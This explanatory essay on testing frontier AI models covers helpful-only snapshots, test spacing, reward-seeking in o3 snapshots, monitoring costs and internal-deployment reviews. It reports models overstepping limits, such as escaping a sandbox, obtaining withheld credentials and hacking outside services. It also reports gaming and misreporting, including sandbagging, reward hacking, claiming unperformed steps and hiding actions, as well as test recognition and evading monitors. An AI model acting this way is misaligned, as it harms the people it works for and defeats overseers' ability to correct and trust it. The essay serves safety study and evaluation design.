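If a company tests only the finished product and it refuses every request for help with a weapon, the company can't tell whether the model is unable to help or could help a great deal once somebody gets past the refusals. Attackers sometimes get past them, and a thief with a copy of the parameters could train them away. Vetted users also get looser safeguards by design. The company therefore needs the helpful-only result to know how much depends on its safeguards.

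Tests of how well a model can run an influence campaign illustrate this. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 was well below the ability needed to run one by itself, and that the fully trained version refused to. In September, the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with the second tier of its scale for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because models now score near the top of the test and the people they try to persuade are simulated. Still, Mythos 5.1 may depend more on its safeguards than Opus 5 does, and testers could not have learned that from refusal rates alone.

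Refusals can also look like a loss of ability. Anthropic searched Opus 4.6's snapshots for signs of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly to appear less capable. It examined about 200 tasks and picked out those where an earlier snapshot's 30th-percentile score was higher than a later snapshot's 70th-percentile score. There were eight:

- three chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear tasks that later snapshots often refused, while the helpful-only snapshot did them well
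- two more tasks in the same field with few refusals and no clear explanation
- two AI research tasks on which every snapshot scored high and reward hacking was common
- one hacking task where the model behaved oddly when it had a short context

Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging, but thinks this check could easily miss a subtle case. The three refused tasks would have been hard to explain without the helpful-only snapshot.

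Anthropic reports that the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks. Its scores may therefore underestimate the model's full ability.

Tests with the filters on can reveal faults that tests of the snapshot alone would miss. Anthropic attacked Fable 5.1 with prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the model reads while it works. In coding tasks without extra protection, 57% of the attempts succeeded. The filters, which were meant to prevent hacking, had sent about 64% of the requests to Opus 4.8, an older model that was easier to hack. Every successful attack came from an answer by Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

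### Triggers for a new round of tests

Safety frameworks used to set numerical intervals for testing. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) and every three months. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from the same year, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, set a goal of testing at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

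Looser rules have mostly replaced these. In their 2025 revisions, OpenAI ties testing to deployments instead of doublings, and Google DeepMind commits to regular tests without the sixfold rule. In September 2026, Anthropic said it tests several snapshots throughout training, publishes a system card with each release and issues regular risk reports. It gave no multiple of compute. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic follows, suggests time, training compute and stages of development as possible triggers and lets companies choose the values.

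Testing a model each time its training compute grows by a set multiple made sense when pre-training used nearly all the compute, but it works badly for RL. By Epoch AI's rough figures in the previous section, all of post-training raises total compute by only about 10%. If a rule required a new test after a fourfold increase, counted from the end of pre-training, no test would be due until post-training had used three times as much compute as pre-training. The model could learn to write exploits long before then.

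The rule also leaves long gaps late in pre-training. If a company uses the same number of chips for 60 days, total computation doubles between day 30 and day 60, so even testing at every doubling leaves a 30-day gap at the end. Testing at every fourfold increase leaves a 45-day gap, from day 15 to day 60.

A better schedule for pre-training would test the model at each doubling, and sooner if a set number of days has passed since the last test. During RL, the company could test weekly, and again whenever it adds a new kind of task, gives the model new tools, or sees an unexplained jump in reward.

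### How the spacing sets the safety margin

A company should set its alarm below the level it considers dangerous, because the model keeps improving between tests and while the company waits for results. If ability grows steadily,

safety margin = growth per day × (days between tests + days until results) + allowance for error

Suppose a model's score on a test of dangerous skills rises by one point a day, and the company thinks the model would be dangerous at 60%. The company tests a snapshot every seven days and gets the results three days later. A snapshot that scores just below the alarm level on day 0 raises no alarm. The company tests the next one on day 7 and gets the result on day 10, when the model may score 10 points higher than it did on day 0.

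A test of 100 questions has a standard error of up to 5 points. If the company tests weekly, a model whose true score is 50% could reach 60% before the next result. To be 95% sure that a model at 50% sets off the alarm, the company has to put the alarm level about 8 points (1.64 standard errors) below 50%.

| Days between tests | Days until results | Growth to allow for | Error | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
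| 3 | 1 | 4 points | 8 points | 48% |
| 7 | 3 | 10 points | 8 points | 42% |
| 28 | 3 | 31 points | 8 points | 21% |

An alarm level of 21% would stop many harmless models, and a company that has seen several false alarms may start to ignore them. Using 400 questions would halve the allowance for error and raise the weekly alarm level from 42% to 46%. Pausing training until the results arrive would raise the alarm level by another three points but leave the chips idle. A company that lets nobody use a snapshot until it has passed needs no allowance for growth in use, although the untested file could still do harm if somebody stole it.

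Anthropic's 2023 policy applied the same reasoning to compute. It called for testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute, with a sixfold safety margin, which left a factor of 1.5 for everything else, including test errors and better ways of using the model. That factor is small, given that Anthropic found on one of its AI research tests that an experimental set of tools more than doubled Opus 4.6's performance without further training.

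RL can raise a score suddenly when the model learns a trick, so the company should run a few cheap tests every day between the full rounds.

### How o3 changed during one training run

The best evidence that a model's motives can change during a training run comes from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) compared four snapshots from an RL run that trained o3 for ability but not safety. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, wanted to know whether the model was learning to please its grader (the program that scores its attempts), which they call reward-seeking.

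It is hard to tell whether a model is trying to please the grader or to do what its developer intended, because both aims produce the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader and the developer. They generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and transcripts about a world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader rewards single quotation marks in code but the company's leadership prefers double ones. They trained one copy of a snapshot on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed, then gave both copies the same tasks.

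The documents had to include the opposing preferences because when the researchers described only one party's preference in earlier trials, models assumed that the others shared it. In that case, a model that switched to single quotation marks might have been trying to please its users.

For each pair of copies, they calculated

gap = logit(rate when the grader wants the behaviour) − logit(rate when the grader wants the opposite)

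where logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The logit makes a change from 90% to 99% count for more than one from 50% to 59%, so behaviours that are common to begin with don't distort the comparison.

Højmark and colleagues tested three aspects of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and invented European regulations. They trained 36 copies of each snapshot to do this. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader over each of the other three parties grew from the early to the late snapshots. The gaps between those other parties changed much less, so it is unlikely that later snapshots just learned the documents better. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

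Another test put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish the task only by breaking that promise.

| Snapshot | Promise broken when the grader wants the task finished | Promise broken when the grader wants honesty | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

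The late snapshot was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A test that happened to give it that impression would have made it look like an improvement. Results were similar on a second task, in which the model could falsify official reports.

To check the method, the researchers trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, each to please one chosen party. The method usually identified the right party. The version trained to please users still favoured the grader slightly on three of four sets of tasks, possibly because the original model already did. The researchers also tested models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. The shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

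All the evidence about change over time comes from one run of one model, on fairly short tasks. These snapshots lacked the safety training that the released o3 had, so the 87% can't be used to estimate how often customers' models break promises. Giving a model false beliefs may also change it in other ways. The researchers had to refine the documents repeatedly before the method worked, so a company that used it on a new model and found no gap couldn't be sure the model lacked the habit.

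Claude Fable 5 also showed signs of this change. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that the model's unspoken reasoning about graders increased over training, and that suppressing its internal representation of the grader lowered its reward. Developers should therefore repeat honesty tests late in RL, even if an early snapshot did well.

### Why habits spread without a direct reward

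RL can strengthen a habit that the reward never mentions. Suppose a model thinks about the grader in half of its attempts, and those attempts earn an average reward of 0.6 while the others earn 0.5. If each update raises the probability of an attempt in proportion to its reward, the share after one update is

0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.55 = 54.5%

The odds grow by a factor of 1.2 with each update. After ten updates, the model thinks about the grader in 86% of its attempts. Real updates are smaller and less regular, but they also raise the odds.

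Biologists describe this with the Price equation. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average equals the covariance between the trait and success, divided by average success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to RL. The first experiments used a small artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but the researchers also gave the actions a separate trait and varied its correlation with quality. Traits positively correlated with quality spread, and negatively correlated traits declined, as the equation predicts. The researchers then tested the equation on small language models.

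Van der Weij and colleagues (2026) set out a broader mathematical framework in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. They predict that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose 1,000 training updates are split evenly among environments. A trick that works in only one environment can be reinforced in 100 updates if there are 10 environments, but in only 10 updates if there are 100. A strategy that works in every environment can be reinforced in all 1,000 updates either way. This is a concern for developers, who usually add variety to stop a model from learning narrow tricks.

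While Anthropic was training Mythos 5.1, some environments in which the model operated a computer accidentally rewarded it for guessing passwords and other credentials. Related cheating then appeared in environments the company had kept out of training. Anthropic checked every environment of this kind and removed the faulty ones from later runs. Weekly tests on environments not used in training could catch such behavior in time to return to an earlier snapshot.

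### When training hides the evidence

Developers often look for cheating by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Training can make this reasoning less informative. Suppose a company accidentally penalizes the model for shortcuts that appear in its reasoning. The model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts, or by taking just as many and no longer mentioning them. In both cases, anyone who reads the reasoning to compare snapshots from before and after the mistake will see an improvement.

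Anthropic made a small mistake of this kind with Opus 4.6. The reward signal took the model's reasoning into account in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes, mostly late in the run. The company tested whether the model hid coded messages in its reasoning, but because the test was expensive, it used a snapshot from before the end of training. Some of the affected episodes may have come after that snapshot. There were so few that the gap probably made no difference, but a larger error late in training could have gone unnoticed.

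Later snapshots may also get better at recognising tests. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, it found that awareness of being tested had increased greatly during training. So a falling rate of bad behaviour can mean either that the model behaves better or that it has learned to recognise when it is being tested. Testers should compare what snapshots do as well as what they write, and include some tasks that are much like ordinary use.

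### What a round of testing costs

OpenAI used more than 700,000 "A100e GPU hours" to search GPT-5.6 automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the safeguards on many different requests. The unit is presumably an hour on a chip equivalent to Nvidia's A100, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. An H100 is about 3.2 times as fast, so the search would have taken about 220,000 H100-hours, or about nine days on a thousand H100s. At $2 per H100-hour, it would have cost about $440,000.

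This is about 7% of the chip time in the earlier estimate for Kimi K2.5's 15-trillion-token training run, and about 0.25% of Epoch AI's lowest estimate for GPT-4.5. OpenAI gave the same figure in the card for the limited preview, so it had done at least this much testing before the full launch. The figure covers only the jailbreak search.

Routine tests cost far less. For a model of K2.5's size, generating a billion tokens at 5% utilisation takes about 360 H100-hours, or $720. Some of the quantities below come from published tests, but the number of tokens per attempt is an assumption.

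| Test of one snapshot | Amount of work | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | 200 tasks, 10 attempts each, 500,000 tokens per attempt | $720 |
| Simulated conversations, including the models that run and mark them | 4,100 investigations of 300,000 tokens | $880 |
| Reward-seeking, by the method used on o3 | 36 trained copies, 151,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens | $1,400 |

The total is $3,000. A frontier model may be several times larger than K2.5 and use long contexts, so $30,000 is a safer estimate. Testing two snapshots a week for eight weeks, one helpful-only and one with safety training, would then cost $480,000, about as much as OpenAI's jailbreak search. A company whose training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars can afford that.

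People for these tests are harder to find than chips. The trial with twenty biologists took up to 400 hours of their time, which would cost up to $40,000 at $100 an hour, not including the time to grade the plans. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) calls existing red-teaming methods a bottleneck because they do not scale. OpenAI therefore trained a model to look for weaknesses in other models.

Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could have influenced the tests or their results, but thought the risk was small in this case. A company can reduce that risk by giving the work to an older model that has already passed its tests. Running the full set of tests on an early snapshot also helps, because the company then finds most of the bugs weeks before the release candidate is ready.

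## Clearing a snapshot for use inside the company

A developer's own staff are usually the first to use a new frontier model for real work, often while it is still in training. In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. Until then, only Anthropic's staff and a limited group of partners could use them.

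Internal use carries risks that a public launch does not. An employee's agent may be able to read the company's source code, start jobs on its computing clusters and edit the software that trains or tests the next model, while a customer's coding agent works with the customer's files. Filters that block requests for weapons or malware do little to reduce these risks, because the employee's request is legitimate and the harm would come from how the model carries it out. The snapshots are also less finished than the eventual product.

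For these reasons, some testers now assess internal use separately. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview

Anthropic used to let staff use a snapshot as soon as its test results during training looked good enough. Early snapshots could then act through coding tools such as Claude Code, sometimes in an automatic mode that asks for less human approval.

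With Mythos Preview, early results from training suggested a large jump in ability, so Anthropic delayed internal use for a 24-hour review, the first time it had done so. It wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. During the review, only a small group of testers could use the first deployable version, and nobody could run it as an agent on ordinary work. Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen quick checks in parallel. (Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings.) The checks included

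- automated conversations in which another model looked for bad behaviour, with a variant in which researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test
- tests of whether the model could get around safeguards, and whether it deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities
- measurements of how much it could work out without writing down any reasoning
- a replay of a week of real requests to Anthropic's internal coding agents
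- a review of its recent behaviour in RL
- attempts by security specialists to get it to steal its own parameters or the company's most important cryptographic keys

After combining the results, the team recommended to the research leadership that the company go ahead. It had found no evidence that the model pursued coherent goals of its own. The model refused to steal parameters or keys even under pressure, and in one case it told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it.

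Less reassuringly, the snapshot was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without setting off a monitor. It also sometimes reported steps it had not carried out, or knowingly submitted incorrect proofs. Anthropic opened the snapshot to staff on 24 February 2026.

### What the review missed

Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents while using the model internally. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, it also stopped all similar evaluations that colleagues were running, despite warnings to be careful. It put internal technical material on a public web page against the user's wishes. In several cases it obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. In a behavioural test, a simulated user asked it to escape from a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and send a message to a researcher. The model did both, then published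 details of its method on several public websites without being asked. In a few cases it tried to hide something it appeared to know was forbidden.

Nearly all of these incidents, including all the most severe, involved versions that predated some of Anthropic's most effective training against such behaviour. The company is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish users' tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden aim. The final version still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake.

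The worst behaviour was very rare. Anthropic's automatic monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single outputs from the model). Clearly dishonest behaviour and unauthorised data transfers each appeared in fewer than 0.0002%. Clear cover-ups appeared in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and Anthropic found none by the final version.

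Anthropic considers Mythos Preview both its best-aligned model up to that time and the one that probably posed the greatest risk from misalignment. It compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, whose clients may be in more danger than a novice's because the guide takes them on harder climbs. The number of incidents depends on how much people use a model as well as on how often it misbehaves:

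incidents = rate per task × number of tasks

If a new model is half as likely as the old one to do something reckless on any given task, but staff give it ten times as many tasks without supervision, they will see five times as many incidents. Each incident may also be more serious, because a more capable model can do more damage.

Anthropic gives several reasons why the review did not catch the worst behaviour. The model that runs the automated conversations has trouble simulating very long working sessions, which is where the company expected problems. Rare behaviour takes many transcripts to find. Limiting access to a few testers protected the company's systems, but those testers tried fewer kinds of work than the whole staff would have. They also had only 24 hours, so they concentrated on the most blatant failures.

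There were also warning signs in training. In a sample of several hundred thousand RL transcripts, the model tried to increase its access to the computer it was working on in about 0.2% of episodes, and tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05%. Anthropic says it saw loosely similar behaviour in training before the model's internal release but could not tell how it would carry over to real use. The sample covers much of the training, so some of these episodes may have come after the review. Even so, behaviour that occurs in one in 500 episodes is easy to find, and a reviewer who expected it to continue in real use would have restricted the agents' permissions more tightly at first. The miss was therefore partly a failure to act on evidence Anthropic already had.

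Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models, after first debugging the tests on an even earlier snapshot. It is also building more tests that run inside the agent tools its staff use. By the time it published the system card, its automated audit could give the model real tools on isolated computers, copies of Anthropic's code, and real earlier sessions to continue. These changes make the tests more realistic, but a day is still too short to observe very rare behaviour directly.

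### How many trials a rare behaviour takes

Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share p of trials and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If testers have seen nothing, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

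p ≈ 3/n

If the rate were any higher, the testers would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. By the same formula, they need about 3/p trials for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs at rate p.

| True rate | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 2,300 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 21% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.3% |
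| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 0.23% |

The last column uses 2,300, the number of sessions in Anthropic's full automated audit. If none of those sessions shows a certain behaviour, the upper bound on its rate is about 1 in 770. An audit of that size during the 24-hour review would almost certainly not have shown a one-in-a-million behaviour.

Three million sessions would be affordable but hard to finish in a day. Under the previous section's assumptions for a model of Kimi K2.5's size, including 300,000 tokens per session, they would take about 324,000 H100-hours and cost about $650,000. Finishing within 24 hours would take about 13,500 H100s, or about 135,000 for a model that costs ten times as much to run.

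The bound also depends on several assumptions, the most doubtful being that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI says that it cannot test a model in every possible environment and has to rely on proxies. Tests can make a model look either better or worse than it is in use. OpenAI found that models which often reason about how a test works respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

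Trials also have to be independent. Anthropic's 2,300 sessions came from about 1,150 scenarios, two per scenario. If a behaviour depended entirely on the scenario, the second session would add no information, and the upper bound would rise from 1 in 770 to about 1 in 380.

The formula also works only if testers recognise every case of the behaviour. If their software detects only half of the cases, testing for a one-in-a-million behaviour takes 6 million trials instead of 3 million.

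The measured rate also depends on what counts as one trial. Anthropic gives some rates per completion and others per transcript, which can contain many completions. If a model tries to get around a restriction in 0.01% of completions, a session with 100 completions has about a 1% chance of containing an attempt. Tests with short sessions will therefore understate the chance of an attempt during a day's work by an agent.

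Testers can find a rare behaviour with fewer trials if they choose situations that provoke it. If a certain kind of blocked task raises the rate of cover-ups from one in a million sessions to one in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 sessions of that kind for a 95% chance of seeing one. Seeing one would tell them that the model sometimes covers up its actions, but not how often it will do so in ordinary work.

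The bound applies to good results too. If Anthropic's software had checked 100,000 transcripts from the final version and found no cover-ups, the upper bound on their rate would be 1 in 33,000, more than 30 times the rate in earlier versions. It would take millions of transcripts to show from monitoring alone that the final version had a lower rate, and staff had used that version for only part of the six weeks before the system card appeared.

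The first weeks of internal use are in effect the test for the rarest behaviour, so a company should plan them as a test. If staff and their agents produce 100,000 monitored transcripts a day without a serious incident, the upper bound on the rate of serious incidents is 1 in 33,000 after one day and one in a million after 30 days. The company could start with agents that cannot delete shared data, publish anything or reach credentials, and relax these limits as the number of incident-free transcripts grows. Strictly, the count starts again whenever staff move to a new snapshot. A company that changes snapshots every two weeks would never get the bound below about 1 in 470,000, so it has good reason to keep the strictest limits in place while the model is changing.

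### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI tightened its rules for internal use after an incident much worse than any that Anthropic reported with Mythos Preview. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and four other services (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI staff later said at a security conference that agents had been working together for months before the hack. The company does not seem to have known this at the time. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

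OpenAI responded by pausing research cluster jobs in which a frontier model could run code or use tools with internet access. It then decided one by one which jobs could safely resume.

A second problem came up in early August. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working exploits without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general goal. OpenAI said that Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face hack. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent,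 including in training and tests.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, it strengthened its research environments, had testers attack them and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned RL run remained on hold while it trained and tested smaller ones. Other research continued, but Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of development over safety.

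Until then, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier RL runs, and had not monitored all other training and use of models with tools. The hack began in a test environment, which is consistent with this gap, but OpenAI had not yet published its technical report on the incident. Forlini notes that without the report's details, it was hard to judge whether the new measures were adequate.

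In the new system, small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger models, which examine the whole course of events. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the job.

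OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it covers. When staff use a model as a coding agent, monitoring therefore raises the total computing by about a fifth. In RL, it adds only about 5% to the total arithmetic, because generation accounts for a quarter of the total. The increase in chip time can be larger. In the earlier RL example, generation took 62.5% of the time, so monitoring would add 12.5% if it used the chips no more efficiently than generation does.

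A developer that spends billions of dollars a year on computing will notice such a cost but can afford it. Monitoring also continues for as long as staff use the model, so unlike a 24-hour review, it can collect the millions of observations needed to detect rare behaviour.

By September, OpenAI had also begun requiring new versions of Astra to pass alignment tests before internal use, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Versions that pass go through a period of restricted use before the company makes them more widely available to staff as coding agents. Astra's snapshots are encrypted, and fewer people can open them.

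OpenAI also compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its internal coding agents. Astra triggered roughly half as many of the more serious flags. A simulation of this size provides good evidence about fairly common problems. But if a particular behaviour never appeared, the upper bound on its rate would still be 1 in 18,000 tasks, and staff might run that many in a short time. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

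The card reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found this mainly in tests where it told the model to avoid detection, and it found no sign that Astra breaks rules more often in ordinary work. Even so, the same 20% of computing may provide less protection with Astra than with the older model.

### A model at work four days after training began

On 8 September, five days after releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, because a fluid that starts at rest and is acted on by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the model is significantly more capable than Astra.

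OpenAI started training the model on 28 August. On 1 September, it put groups of agents running the model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The group that solved Navier–Stokes had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents had started. Partway through, OpenAI switched the agents to a version of the model with more training. OpenAI was still training the model when it published the result.

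Some critics concluded that OpenAI could not have known whether the model was aligned when, four days into training, it set thousands of copies to work. They also argued that if a company can get a generation ahead of Astra in about a week, pauses like those OpenAI had just described will not slow development much.

The second argument probably relies too heavily on the dates. Pre-training a frontier model takes months, so OpenAI most likely started on 28 August from a snapshot it already had, and the week's work added to much earlier work. A pause in RL still delays everything that depends on it. The first argument is harder to dismiss. The starting snapshot may have been well tested, but the study of o3 in the previous section suggests that a model's motives can change during RL, and this model was changing quickly enough for OpenAI to replace it partway through the project.

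OpenAI does not seem to have answered these critics directly. It says in the announcement that it maintained the same strict safeguards as in all its tests of frontier models, including monitoring and isolation. It also says it is focusing on understanding the model, and that its goals may require "more deliberate choices about the pace of progress". It does not mention an alignment test before the agents started or before the switch to the newer version.

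Isolation reasonably addresses much of the danger, since agents that can only read a stored copy of the internet have fewer ways to cause harm outside. Monitoring is less effective because the agents write so quickly. The group that solved Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens, at roughly 150,000 per agent per hour. The August rules allow staff up to an hour between the first sign of a problem and a decision, and a single agent could write as much text as a novel in that time.

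OpenAI called the project an evaluation of the new model, which shows a weakness in any rule that applies only to internal deployment. Ten thousand agents running code for days on problems the company wants solved pose much the same risks whether the company calls their work a test or a deployment. A better rule would require a review whenever agents exceed a set number, run unattended for longer than a set time or gain access to certain tools. It would apply again when the company replaces the snapshot.

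### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Companies mostly judge for themselves whether their internal use of models is safe. Anthropic publishes its reasoning in regular reports, and its August 2026 *Risk Report* describes how it reviews models before using them internally. The report covers the company's models as of 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" that was slightly more capable overall.

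In the part on misalignment, Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophe is low for several separate reasons. It claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that the misalignment it knows of would probably do little harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour. It also claims that its safeguards would probably limit the damage if something did go wrong. Anthropic lists weaknesses in this argument, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their abilities and habits could change suddenly as they grow.

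METR reviewed this part in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. But they gave more weight to the limits of the models' abilities than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the models were probably not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, even if they were misaligned.

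They were much less satisfied with the evidence that the models were aligned, which they called "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal it if the risk were higher. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but METR states that Anthropic removed nothing and that METR's conclusions did not change during Anthropic's checks. Since METR published sharp criticism despite Anthropic's veto power, the criticism is probably not exaggerated.

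METR had much more access, including to a large amount of unpublished data, for a November review of a different risk: that AI could greatly speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

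The October conclusion depends mainly on what the models could not do in July 2026, so it weakens as staff start using more capable models. To keep calling the risk low, Anthropic would need better evidence about its models' alignment and its own monitoring, the two areas where METR found the report lacking.

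## Giving outside testers the version that will be released

Outside testers can learn more by running a model than by reading the company's report on it, but a thorough test takes weeks, and the developer usually keeps training the model in the meantime. The testers may end up reporting on a snapshot that customers will never use. If they wait for the final snapshot, they have only a few days to test it before release. In practice, many testers have had only a few days with an early snapshot.

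### How long testers have had

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most tests. AEF-1, a standard that testing organisations developed through the AI Evaluator Forum, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. miclchen quotes both documents in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* and lists the access periods that developers and testers have published.

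miclchen compiled the list with the help of an AI model and checked only some of it. In the table below, the entries for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra follow the companies' system cards, and the entry for GPT-5.6 Sol follows the tester's own report, by METR (2026). The entries for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 rely on miclchen's quotations from OpenAI's cards. AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, and SecureBio tests models for biological risks.

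| Model and release date | Tester | Access before release | Working days | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, 27 Feb 2025 | METR | 7 days | about 5 | earlier snapshot |
| GPT-5, 7 Aug 2025 | METR | from 10 July | 20, about 15 of them spent testing | early snapshot at first |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 Sept 2025 | UK AISI | from 22 September | at most 5 | early snapshot |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 Feb 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 | early snapshot |
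| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 Feb 2026 | Apollo Research | from 24 January | fewer than 8 | an early snapshot and one other |
| GPT-5.5, 23 Apr 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 | two pre-release snapshots |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 July 2026 | METR | length not published | unknown | final snapshot and a "railfree" version |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 Sept 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | at most 3 | near-final version |

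Only GPT-5 reaches 20 days. METR states that it got access four weeks before the release, and its evaluation took about three weeks. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that its longest continuous access for any outside tester was between two and three weeks, which is less than METR's four. OpenAI may have counted the time testers spent working rather than the time since they first got the model.

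In the same comparison, Google DeepMind reported three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok 4. Neither company named its testers, so outsiders can't ask the testers how they used the time.

Outside testers have not clearly been getting more time as models have become more capable. METR had access to OpenAI's o1-preview for six days in 2024, and Apollo had access to Astra, a far more dangerous model, for three. But these are only the cases with a published length, and developers may have given other testers more time.

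The EU code gives 20 days as an example of a suitable period, so a developer that offers less time has not necessarily broken it. The code also lets a developer skip outside tests if it has shown that the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or if it looked for qualified testers and found none.

### Why Apollo did not assess Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo, which tests models for deception and sabotage, received one snapshot of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, ten days before the launch. Its preliminary tests showed no blatant misalignment, but the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably in a test, so its good behaviour was weak evidence that it was aligned.

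Apollo concluded that learning much more would require substantial new experiments that would take a long time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. In a summary it co-wrote for the system card, it asked readers not to treat its work as evidence for or against the model's alignment. This was better than publishing the preliminary result alone, because many readers would have taken "no blatant misalignment" as a pass.

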